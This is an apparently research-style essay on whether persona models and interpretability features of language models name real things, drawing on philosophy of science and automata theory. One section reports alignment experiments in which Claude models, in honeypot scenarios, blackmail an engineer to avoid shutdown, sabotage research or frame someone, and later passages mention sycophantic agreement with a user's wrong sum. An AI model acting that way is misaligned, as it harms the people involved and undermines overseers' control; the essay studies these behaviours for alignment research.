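How much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains is an open question. At one extreme, the network is like an alien with goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask. People call this alien a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a router, a simple mechanism that switches between personas in a way that serves a goal no single persona has. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might change persona whenever the user seems bored.

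An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to choose between conceptual models of a language model. The network was given text to continue from the user's turn rather than the Assistant's. In it, the user promised to flip a coin, then ask for a calculation about dice if it came up heads or a program to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The text stopped just before the result, and the network gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The same bias towards the task Claude prefers appeared across 50 versions, including ones with heads and tails swapped, whereas the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

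The base model behaved as janus would expect, but the post-trained network no longer predicted coin flips neutrally. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as on the shoggoth view. It may have learned to expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may affect every text the network produces, which would be consistent with the operating-system view. *The Persona Selection Model* treats the result as compatible with all three explanations.

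### Whether training changes a whole character

If a chatbot has a unified character, what it learns in one setting should affect its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. They used honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and could blackmail him. The others offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

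| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with examples of an AI declining the bait | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

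The advice came from ordinary conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some oversight, and the model helped the user think it through. In the honeypots, the model faced the dilemma itself while acting on its own with tools such as email. Training on the advice still worked as well as the best honeypot training, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model scored better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

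The subject of the conversations had little effect by itself. Before training, Claude had rewritten every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. This is consistent with the persona selection model, because explaining why blackmail would be wrong narrows down an AI's character more than merely not blackmailing anyone. An AI that doesn't blackmail anyone might be honest or timid, or might not have noticed the chance.

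But a habit of careful ethical reasoning would also explain the figures, without any unified character. Other results from the same work suggest a less unified character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona.

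By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic about training of this sort. Lindsey (2026), who had helped set out the persona selection model that February, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also describes a case of narrow learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

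Using Kulveit's distinction, one could say that honeypot training mostly changed the surface, while training on the advice changed the character. But this is too easy to say after the fact. The explanation is informative only if someone can predict which layer a set of examples will change, and so far the best predictor seems to be whether the examples include good reasons.

The persona selection model can also account for narrow learning, since it allows for many versions of the Assistant and the context determines which one appears. Each added version makes the model somewhat less predictive. If the Assistant in a chat window and the Assistant with an email account are different characters, a developer who knows one can predict little about the other. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas more modestly, as "collections of correlated propensities". On that definition, unity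 is a matter of degree and can be measured by how well conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another. For Sonnet 4, the evidence suggests a fair amount of unity on ethical dilemmas, with gaps that depend on a detail as small as a name.

### Whether a good conceptual model must match something inside

The best argument that something inside a language model must correspond to sorts of person is that asking "what sort of person would write this?" can correctly predict the effects of training in new cases, which would be odd if the network contained nothing of the kind. Researchers have also found likely candidates. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* reports patterns of activity inside models that control their character traits. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a feature became more active after the kind of training that makes a model broadly malicious. Amplifying the feature increased the bad behaviour,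 and suppressing it reduced it. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on something the network had already learned from text about such people.

However, an account can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about its cause, as the schoolchild account of Claude's arithmetic was. *The Persona Selection Model* gives the example of a network that can simulate Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. A user would see the same denials either way, so "the Assistant is hiding something" would predict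 them equally well, even though it would be true only of Alice.

The internal findings are also weaker evidence than they look. Patterns for single traits do not amount to a character, and the pattern for "evil" breaks down further into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Researchers looked for traits that have human names. Marks and colleagues concede that features kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones a network learns later, which would make the evidence seem to support their model more strongly than it does.

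The example of Alice and Bob shows that a conceptual model can succeed without matching the mechanism. Broad transfer still implies something about the model's internal structure. Training affects later behaviour only through the weights, so if training a model to give good advice also stops it from blackmailing people, some of the weights changed by that training must also affect its behaviour in the blackmail scenario. The shared part might be a representation of the Assistant's character, but it might equally be a habit of reasoning or a router that has become more likely to select a scrupulous persona. Interventions could help identify it. If researchers found a feature that the advice training had strengthened, they could suppress it and see whether the good advice and the good conduct disappeared together.

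## How philosophers of science treat unobservable entities

Scientists have long explained what they observe by things they can't observe, such as electrons and intelligence, and philosophers still disagree about whether the success of these explanations justifies believing in those things. The same question now arises for personas and features, because the persona selection model correctly predicts some odd effects of training, and traced circuits correctly predict much of what happens when researchers suppress a feature.

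Grover Maxwell's *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) introduces the dispute with an invented story. Before microscopes exist, a scientist called Jones guesses that tiny creatures, which he names crobes, carry diseases from person to person. He persuades people to avoid the sick and to heat or chemically treat whatever they have touched, and within ten years the death rate falls by 40%. Philosophers complain that nobody could ever see a crobe. Some call the theory a tool, like a hammer, and think it makes no sense to ask what it refers to. Others take "there are crobes on this towel" to mean only that people who handle the towel will probably fall ill unless someone heats it first, and so on. The followers of a psychologist named Pelter allow that crobes may exist but want medical research to ignore them and look directly for laws that link contact with illness. Then someone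 invents the microscope, and scientists can see the crobes.

Jones was lucky. Researchers who study features in a neural network already have all its numbers, and no better lens is on the way.

### Realism and the no-miracles argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes realism as a positive attitude towards theories, including what they imply about unobservable things. For example, a scientific realist would have believed in microbes before the microscope. Some philosophers define realism by the aims of science, but most realists also think science often finds at least approximate truth.

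According to Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), the most influential argument for scientific realism is Hilary Putnam's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true. Satellite navigation, for example, depends on corrections from the theory of relativity, and it would be extraordinary if it kept giving accurate positions when that theory was badly wrong about space and time.

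This is an inference to the best explanation, as Niiniluoto explains in *Successful science without miracles*. Someone making such an inference compares the possible explanations of some evidence and concludes that the best one is probably true. Jones reasoned this way when he found that heating a towel stopped it from spreading disease. Realists reason the same way about science as a whole, taking the approximate truth of theories to be the best explanation of their success. Critics object that this argument is circular because it uses the form of inference it is meant to defend.

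A different objection concerns probability. Let $T$ mean that a theory is approximately true and $S$ that it is successful. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

Suppose that 90% of approximately true theories succeed and 10% of the others do. If only one theory in a hundred is approximately true, a successful theory has about an 8% chance of being one of them. Inferring from a theory's success that it is probably approximately true, while ignoring how rare such theories are, commits the base rate fallacy. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied to this objection that the success rate in a field is evidence about how rare approximately true theories are. If half the theories in a field succeed, the same 90% and 10% figures imply that half are approximately true and that a successful one has a 90% chance of being so.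 Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, instead rejects the objection because it treats theories as random draws from a population.

Anti-realists dispute the untested assumption that only 10% of false theories succeed. If half of false theories succeeded, a field in which half the theories succeed would contain no approximately true ones. Some historical evidence supports a figure higher than 10%. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel predicted the behaviour of light very accurately by treating it as waves in the ether, a medium that physicists later concluded does not exist. Realists usually reply that part of Fresnel's theory was right, but they then have to identify which part.

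### Constructive empiricism

Bas van Fraassen set out the leading alternative to realism in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes his definition: "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. He holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen reads "there are crobes" as a claim that is literally true or false, unlike the philosophers who compared Jones's theory to a hammer. He thinks people can use the theory, and even work within it every day, without deciding whether that claim is true.

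The best argument for this view is that believing in unobservable things adds a risk of being wrong without adding any testable success. An empirically adequate theory gets right every observation that a true theory does. Van Fraassen also argued that science succeeds because scientists throw out the theories that fail. Realists answer that this explains why the surviving theories are good, just as auditions explain why an orchestra has good players, but not what makes any particular theory succeed.

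The main objection is that constructive empiricists need a boundary between the observable and the unobservable, and Maxwell had already argued that nobody can draw one in a principled way. A person can look through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope or a strong one, and each step is small. If observing requires the unaided eye, then someone looking through a closed window only infers that it is raining. Molecules form a similar series, from hydrogen through proteins to a diamond, which is a single molecule that anyone can see. Maxwell thought it absurd that things should exist more fully as they get bigger. He added that the limits of observation could change, since a human mutant might be born who can see ultraviolet light.

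*Microscopes*, a chapter by the philosopher Ian Hacking, reports van Fraassen's reply. We can walk up to what we see through binoculars, and astronauts could go and see the moons of Jupiter, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. Similarly, a jet's vapour trail forms much as an electron's track does in a cloud chamber, but we can see the jet itself once it lands, and we can never see the electron.

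This answers part of the objection. A vague boundary can still separate clear cases, as it does between bald people and hairy ones, and constructive empiricists claim that we have less reason to believe in small things, not that small things exist less. It is harder to see why good reasons for belief should stop where human eyesight does, because eyes also make mistakes and we check them much as we check instruments.

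Hacking argues that biologists learn to see with a microscope by doing things, not just by peering through it as both sides imagine. They push a glass needle into a cell, inject fluid into a particular part and watch what happens. This experience helps them tell real structures from artefacts. As late as the 1860s, scientists seriously debated whether certain globules seen under microscopes belonged to living tissue, and the globules turned out to be artefacts. Hacking also argues from coincidence. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes work by quite different physical processes, so if both show the same dots in the same places in a blood platelet, it would be preposterous to think that separate errors had produced them.

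Features in a network don't fit on Maxwell's series, because magnifying an activation reveals nothing more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers must posit and then look for. A series closer to Maxwell's would run from raw activations to averages, then to probes, and then to the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the activations using only a few active units at a time. Assumptions increase along this series. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition. A constructive empiricist could treat the raw activations as the observable data and stay neutral about everything built on them, but the steps are small here too, and it isn't obvious where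 belief should stop.

### Rival explanations, known and unknown

Underdetermination can last until someone does the right experiment, or it can be permanent. Van Fraassen took an example of the permanent kind from Newton's physics. One physicist might hold that the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and another that it drifts through absolute space at a constant speed. Newton's laws imply the same observations in both cases. Realists often say that simplicity or explanatory power can decide between such theories. Van Fraassen regards these as good reasons to use a theory but not to believe it.

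Pierre Duhem gave another reason why evidence may not decide between theories. Scientists need extra assumptions to derive a prediction from a theory, so if the stars are not where the theory predicts, an astronomer can keep the theory and conclude that the telescope is faulty. Someone who suppresses a feature in a network and sees no change in the output has similar choices. The feature may not do what its label suggests, the suppression may have been incomplete, or another part of the network may have taken over its role.

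Exact rivals such as the drifting solar system are hard to find in most sciences, although there are proofs that the behaviour of some neural networks doesn't determine their mechanism. Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, from *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), doesn't depend on finding any. Scientists who infer the best explanation can only choose among the explanations that someone has thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported just as well, and that later scientists accepted. If so, scientists today are probably missing some too. Darwin, for example, explained inheritance by particles that every part of the body sends to the reproductive organs. He did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material.

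The usual reply is that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, and that they have better instruments and search the possibilities more thoroughly. This is a fair point about mature fields, but it is less convincing for the study of neural networks, which is young and has already had surprises. Someone asked in 2020 how a language model might add would probably have suggested carrying digits or memorising a table. They would have been much less likely to suggest representing numbers as a helix, or using one route for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

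There may also be explanations that people are unable to think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. They argue that research on mechanisms can succeed only if such concepts are few or unimportant. They call the assumption that people can understand what matters in a network the principle of explanatory optimism, and they state it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true. If it is false, the best explanation researchers can think of could be wrong, however carefully they compare the candidates.

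### Entity realism

Hacking thought philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and not enough to experiments. A review of his book *Representing and Intervening* in the London Review of Books retells how he became a realist. A friend described an experiment that looked for free quarks by changing the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium. When Hacking asked how the experimenters changed the charge, the friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

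Hacking's *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) distinguishes testing whether something exists from using it. After J. J. Thomson found in 1897 that hot metal gave off negatively charged particles, he set out to measure their mass. Later physicists learned enough about what electrons do to build devices that use them to affect something else. Hacking held that the electron was no longer hypothetical at that stage. An advantage of his position is that it survives changes of theory, since physicists have revised their account of the electron several times and can still spray a ball with electrons.

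The main objection to Hacking's manipulation test is that people need a theory to know what they are manipulating. Eighteenth-century chemists produced metal by heating ore with charcoal. They described this as moving phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, from the charcoal into the ore. They could do this at will, even though phlogiston does not exist. A defender of Hacking can answer that the chemists never knew phlogiston's powers well enough to build anything that depended on them. This answer helps, but it makes the test a matter of degree and brings back some of the theory that Hacking hoped to do without.

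By this standard, suppressing a feature to see whether the output changes is still a test of a hypothesis. The feature becomes a tool when researchers use it to learn about something else. Swapping Texas features for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly meets the standard. The model still answered with a state capital, so the swap also revealed something about the part of the circuit that finds capitals. The arithmetic features are less well understood. Suppressing "ends in 9" changed the answer, but not quite in the way the label suggests.

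### Structural realism and Newman's objection

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that realists should believe in the structure a theory describes and stay neutral about what has that structure. His main example was Fresnel's theory of light. Its equations for how much light a glass surface reflects and transmits survived almost unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, but physicists later abandoned the ether that Fresnel had assumed. Worrall's position directly addresses the historical objection to the no-miracles argument, because it explains both why Fresnel's theory worked and why physicists were right to abandon part of it.

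The mathematician Max Newman had found a serious difficulty sixty years earlier, in a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know about some hidden things is that there is a relation among them with a certain structure. Call the structure $(M, R)$, where $M$ is a set and $R$ is a set of ordered pairs from $M$. Now take any other set $D$ with as many members, pair off the members of the two sets with a one-to-one map $f$, and define

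$$R' = \{(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) \in R\}$$

Then $R'$ is a relation on $D$ with the same structure as $R$. For example, three people can be ordered by age. The list of pairs (cup, Moon), (Moon, Tuesday) and (cup, Tuesday) is a relation with the same structure, and it orders a cup, the Moon and last Tuesday. So the claim that some things have this structure is true of any collection of three or more things, and it gives information only about how many things there are.

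Structural realists can add that the structure must also fit what people observe. But if the hidden relations may be anything at all, they are claiming only that the theory is empirically adequate and that there are enough hidden things, which is hardly more than van Fraassen accepts. They can also require the relation to be natural or causal, unlike my list of pairs. That blocks the objection, but then they claim to know more than structure. Saatsi (2005) calls this the problem of unintended models and thinks that philosophers have mostly misunderstood it. Stemeroff (2022) makes a related demand on Worrall's use of history. The realist must show that equations not only survived a change of theory but also represent some aspect of the world.

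Newman's objection applies to claims that a network's activations "have the structure of" something. Suppose someone reports that a model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 correspond to 100 points on a helix. If any one-to-one correspondence counts, this is true of any model that has a different activation pattern for each number. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is much more informative, because one short formula covers all the numbers and its predictions largely held up when they intervened on the model. A theorem makes the same worry precise by showing that any algorithm can be aligned with any network if the alignment is allowed to be complicated enough.

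### How psychology justifies hidden constructs

Psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence have no definitive measure to compare a questionnaire against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described a solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists assume that people have some attribute, called a construct, and that their test results reflect it. They justify the construct by placing it in what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of laws that link constructs to one another or to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve something observable.

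For an anxiety questionnaire, the laws might imply that scores rise before an examination, fall after a calming drug, and agree with the ratings of people who know the person well. Each correct prediction supports both the questionnaire and the idea of anxiety behind it. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the supposed laws may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test. This is Duhem's problem again, and they deal with it gradually, by adding different kinds of tests until one explanation looks much more likely than the others.

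The main weakness is that a loose enough network can fit any result, and results support a theory only to the extent that its predictions could have failed. If a theory allows for anxious people either to score high or to hide their anxiety and score low, no score counts against it.

Construct validity suits conceptual models of AI quite well. A hidden variable such as "how genuine the emergency appears to the model" is a construct in this sense, and researchers can test it with only black-box access. With internal access, they can also test predictions about activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect construct validity to a warning that researchers may agree on the data and the statistics but interpret them differently because they started from different theories.

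### A no-miracles argument for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of networks to name real things, not just useful fictions. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of what it has learned internally. They argue that such explanations exist and that researchers can find them, using Putnam's reasoning twice.

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about cases that were not in their training data.
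2. If a network's representations and computations corresponded to nothing in the training data, and so to nothing in the world, this accuracy would be a miracle.
3. A straightforward explanation is better than a miracle.
4. So the network's representations correspond to things in the world, and its computations contain an approximately true theory of its task.

The second application concerns the explanations that researchers propose.

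1. A proposed explanation predicts the activations at each layer very successfully.
2. Those activations count as representations when researchers intervene on them.
3. It would be a great coincidence if both were true and the explanation did not match the mechanism.
4. So the explanation approximately matches the ur-explanation.

Networks often do well on new cases, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede, success on a task can come from memorised answers or a collection of crude rules. GPT-4 counted letters far better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, so its accuracy at 30 alone would not show that it had a good theory of counting. The premise requires success across the whole range of a task.

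The claim that success would otherwise be a miracle is plausible in a weak form. Training selects weights that predict well, but this doesn't explain why those weights work on new inputs. The obvious explanation is that they correspond in some way to patterns in the data. It is less certain that they correspond to the world, because a language model could track patterns in how people write about cities without representing cities. The correspondence also doesn't have to divide into separate parts that each stand for one thing, since a network could contain an excellent model of the weather in which no particular pattern stood for a storm.

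*Explaining AI’s successes* (2026) draws a weaker conclusion for this sort of reason. Using the AI weather forecasting system GraphCast as its example, it makes a no-miracles argument only for "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were about anything. This conclusion is easier to defend, but because even anti-realists can accept it, it can't settle their dispute with realists.

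Even preferring a straightforward explanation to a miracle is an inference to the best explanation, which van Fraassen would decline to make. Anyone who accepts such inferences in physics has little reason to reject them about AI models.

In the second application, an explanation must predict the activations at every layer, which is hard to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a small network that adds numbers on a clock face as an example of success. They say that some other explanations fit less well, and that the network performs worse when researchers substitute these explanations for part of its computation. The purpose of an explanation also affects how closely it has to fit. They quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that somebody has to choose how to measure the precision.

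The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for calling activations representations. The activations must carry information about some property, so that a probe can read it. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And the network must be able to misrepresent, so that inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property makes the network treat the input as if it had it. Together, these criteria require much more than a successful probe, and researchers can test all of them.

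The appeal to coincidence is the weakest step. Suppose an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives every intervention. It could do so without luck and still not be the one true explanation, because the same network may have several good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the ur-explanation is unique, but nothing in the premises rules out a second one. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it gives match the network's at each layer. A complete record of the computation matches them perfectly, but they rightly think this "straightforward explanation" a poor one because it is neither short nor illuminating. Which short explanations are illuminating depends, as they acknowledge, on the concepts and aims of the people reading them. The argument therefore supports believing that a very successful explanation has captured something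 about the mechanism, but not that the network divides into parts in only one correct way.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of one true division. Sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where cells, organs and whole animals are all real and nobody asks which is the true level, though people who expect a single correct answer treat it as a fault in the method. Realists can accept the comparison, since an organ made of cells is still real. They would have a bigger problem if two divisions at the same level of detail contradicted each other about what causes what.

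### What researchers seem to believe

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to find out which view machine-learning researchers take for granted. Culcu sorts papers into four positions according to what they imply about the structure in a network's representations. Structural realists hold that the structure exists in nature and that science discovers it. Structural idealists hold that people impose it to organise and predict. Eliminative structuralists hold that only structure exists, and that units and features are just positions in it. Non-eliminative structuralists accept that units and features also exist, but define them by their positions in the structure.

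A decision tree assigns each paper to a position based on whether the paper treats the parts of a network as things in their own right, whether it presents structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether the structure is a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealism, one as eliminative and one as non-eliminative. None were classified as structural realism.

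Culcu concludes that the field has "overwhelmingly" taken a pragmatic and instrumentalist view, but five papers are too few to show that. One person coded all the papers and chose them partly because they were easy to follow without specialist knowledge. They include general discussions and surveys of interpretability, and none of them traces a circuit. The main evidence for calling one of them idealist is a passage about why people want interpretations, which doesn't settle whether the structure they interpret exists.

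Researchers who study mechanisms often write more like realists. Williams and colleagues quote a review that describes the aim as finding "the true, disentangled features" of a network. Such phrases may just be a manner of speaking, but they suggest that a larger sample would have looked different.

### A feature that researchers can read and change

Suppose researchers train a probe that reads the user's suggested answer from a chatbot's activations. When they suppress the pattern the probe reads, the chatbot stops agreeing that 36 + 59 is 85 and answers 95. When they copy the pattern into a conversation where the user gave no opinion, the chatbot answers 85. The pattern then meets all three of Harding's criteria, and researchers would naturally call it the chatbot's representation of what the user believes.

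A realist would accept that description if it explained the results better than rival explanations did, such as that the pattern merely marks the last number that looked like an answer. A constructive empiricist would run the same experiments and could use the same label to predict what the chatbot will do, without believing that the pattern is about anyone's beliefs. Constructive empiricism doesn't make it any safer to rely on the label in a new setting, because believing that a theory is empirically adequate includes believing that its predictions will hold in untested cases.

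An entity realist would care most about what else the researchers could do with the pattern. If they could turn it up by known amounts to measure how strongly a later layer counteracts flattery, they would have good reason to believe the pattern is real, even if their theory of it later changed. A structural realist would accept claims about relations, for example that this pattern competes with another that carries the correct sum, but would be cautious about saying what either pattern is. Those relations have to be causal and testable by intervention to avoid Newman's objection.

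Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "feature". Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern inside the network, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. Few people doubt that the vehicle exists, since anyone with internal access can print the numbers that make it up. The interventions are strong evidence that the vehicle affects the answer, but weaker evidence about its content, because both experiments would have had the same results if the pattern marked any wrong answer in the conversation, whoever had suggested it.

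Cronbach and Meehl's method is the most useful here because it involves looking for cases in which one possible content of the pattern applies and another doesn't. For example, the user could quote a friend's answer of 85 to reject it, or hint at an answer without writing a number. If the pattern carries 85 as strongly when the user rejects that answer as when the user accepts it, it doesn't represent what the user believes.

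## When behaviour leaves the mechanism open

A short argument concludes that someone with only black-box access to a model can't find out how it works.

1. At least two different mechanisms would give the same outputs for every input the observer can try.
2. The observer's evidence consists only of those inputs and outputs.
3. So the evidence can't favour one of these mechanisms over another.

Bayes' rule shows why the conclusion follows. Let $D$ be the observed outputs, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two mechanisms that give $D$ the same probability. Then

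$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \cdot \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

When two mechanisms predict the same outputs, collecting more outputs does not change the odds between them. But an observer who already had good reason to think one mechanism much more likely can still think so, which makes this underdetermination milder than it first seems.

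*Gears vs Behavior* illustrates the argument with a closed gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. A box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel identically, so nobody could tell from a record of the crank's and wheel's motion which box produced it. The record can still rule out some mechanisms. If the wheel's rotation depends only on the crank's current motion, the box probably contains no flywheel, because a flywheel would carry over some of the earlier motion.

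Behaviour can reveal more when combined with background knowledge. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's figures with guesses about how people make dice and concluded, without measuring the dice, that one was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces than in the other two directions. The first premise is therefore a claim about particular mechanisms, and someone has to check it in each case.

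### Two machines that track parity

Anyone can check the simplest cases by hand. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and, after each symbol, outputs 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. Two states are enough for this. Each 1 switches the machine to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

Another machine does the same job with four states. It counts the 1s from 0 to 3, then starts again from 0, and outputs 1 in states 1 and 3.

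| Input so far | State of the two-state machine | State of the four-state machine | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | even | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 1101 | odd | 3 | 1 |

The two machines give the same output for every string, because subtracting fours from a number never changes whether it is odd. But they differ internally, since after two 1s, only the two-state machine is back in its starting state. The four-state machine also stores whether the number of 1s is divisible by four, which never affects its output.

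Anyone who could read the states would see the difference after two 1s, when the two-state machine is back in its starting state and the four-state machine is not. An intervention would also show it. Suppose an engineer feeds in 11 and rewires the machine's current state to output 1 instead of 0. This also changes the output at the start of a string in the two-state machine, but not in the four-state machine.

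Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, define a relation between machines that depends on their internal steps. One machine strongly simulates another if each of the other's states can be matched with one of its own, so that matched states give the same output and every input leads from matched states to matched states. The two-state machine strongly simulates the four-state one, with "even" matched to 0 and 2 and "odd" to 1 and 3. The four-state machine does not strongly simulate the two-state one, because two 1s always return the two-state machine to the state it was in but never do so in the four-state machine. Calude and colleagues also draw two ten-state machines that behave identically although neither strongly simulates the other. So two machines can behave the same without one being a simpler version of the other.

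They also prove that merging all the states that behave identically on every input string produces the smallest machine with that behaviour, and that any two such smallest machines are the same except for the names of their states. Complete behaviour therefore determines the smallest machine, but the box may contain a different one. A trained network may well not be the smallest possible, since training selects weights that predict well. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has at least two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin".

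Observed behaviour is also never complete. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, if all $r$ states of a machine are distinguishable, a string of $r - 1$ symbols is enough to tell any two of them apart. But when the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can identify every machine from its behaviour. For example, a machine that reports parity correctly for a million symbols and then outputs 0 forever would pass every shorter parity test. According to the same article, a large share of machines can still be identified.

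### A starting state that no experiment reveals

Edward Moore, who began the study of such experiments in 1956, also considered an observer who knows a machine's whole design but not its starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives his theorem that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. The following four-state machine has this property.

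| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in A. It shows 0, so the observer can rule out D. If the observer now enters 0, the next output is 1, which rules out B. But A and C both lead to D on that input, so no later output can show which of them the machine started in. If the observer enters 1 instead, the next output rules out C, but A and B both lead to C on that input, so those two can no longer be told apart. Whichever input the observer enters first destroys information that only the other could have revealed.

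*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring an electron's position accurately makes its momentum less certain. In Moore's case, an observer with two copies of the machine in the same starting state can easily avoid this by entering 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The two results together identify A.

People who test language models can usually do something similar by replaying a conversation from the beginning. Moore's problem is more serious for an AI agent that keeps notes between sessions if the tester can't copy or reset the notes, because asking the agent about one note might change what it has stored.

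### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

Unlike real systems, the parity machines never make errors. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a noisy pair and calculated how much evidence each kind of experiment gives. One is a recurrent network of four units, which feed back into one another. Apart from random errors, each unit turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. The experimenter sets an input unit and reads the output two updates later. The signal passes through all the other units in the recurrent network and follows a single path in the chain, yet each input gives each output with exactly the same probability in both.

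The difference matters in integrated information theory, a disputed theory that identifies consciousness with a quantity written $\varphi$. $\varphi$ depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and it is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. If the theory is right, only the recurrent network is conscious. He and colleagues don't take a side on that. They chose $\varphi$ because behaviour doesn't determine it, and asked whether any experiment could measure it.

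Their answer uses a measure of evidence per trial. Let $\theta$ be the actual mechanism, let $\theta'$ be a mechanism that would make the claim under test false, and let $P_\theta^a$ be the probabilities of the results when the experimenter takes action $a$. Then

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w} \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\right)$$

Here $w_a$ is the share of trials in which the experimenter takes action $a$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one trial raises the log odds in favour of $\theta$. The experimenter chooses the best mix of actions, and the rival that is hardest to tell from $\theta$ sets the value. A procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true, and has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of confirming it if it is false, needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

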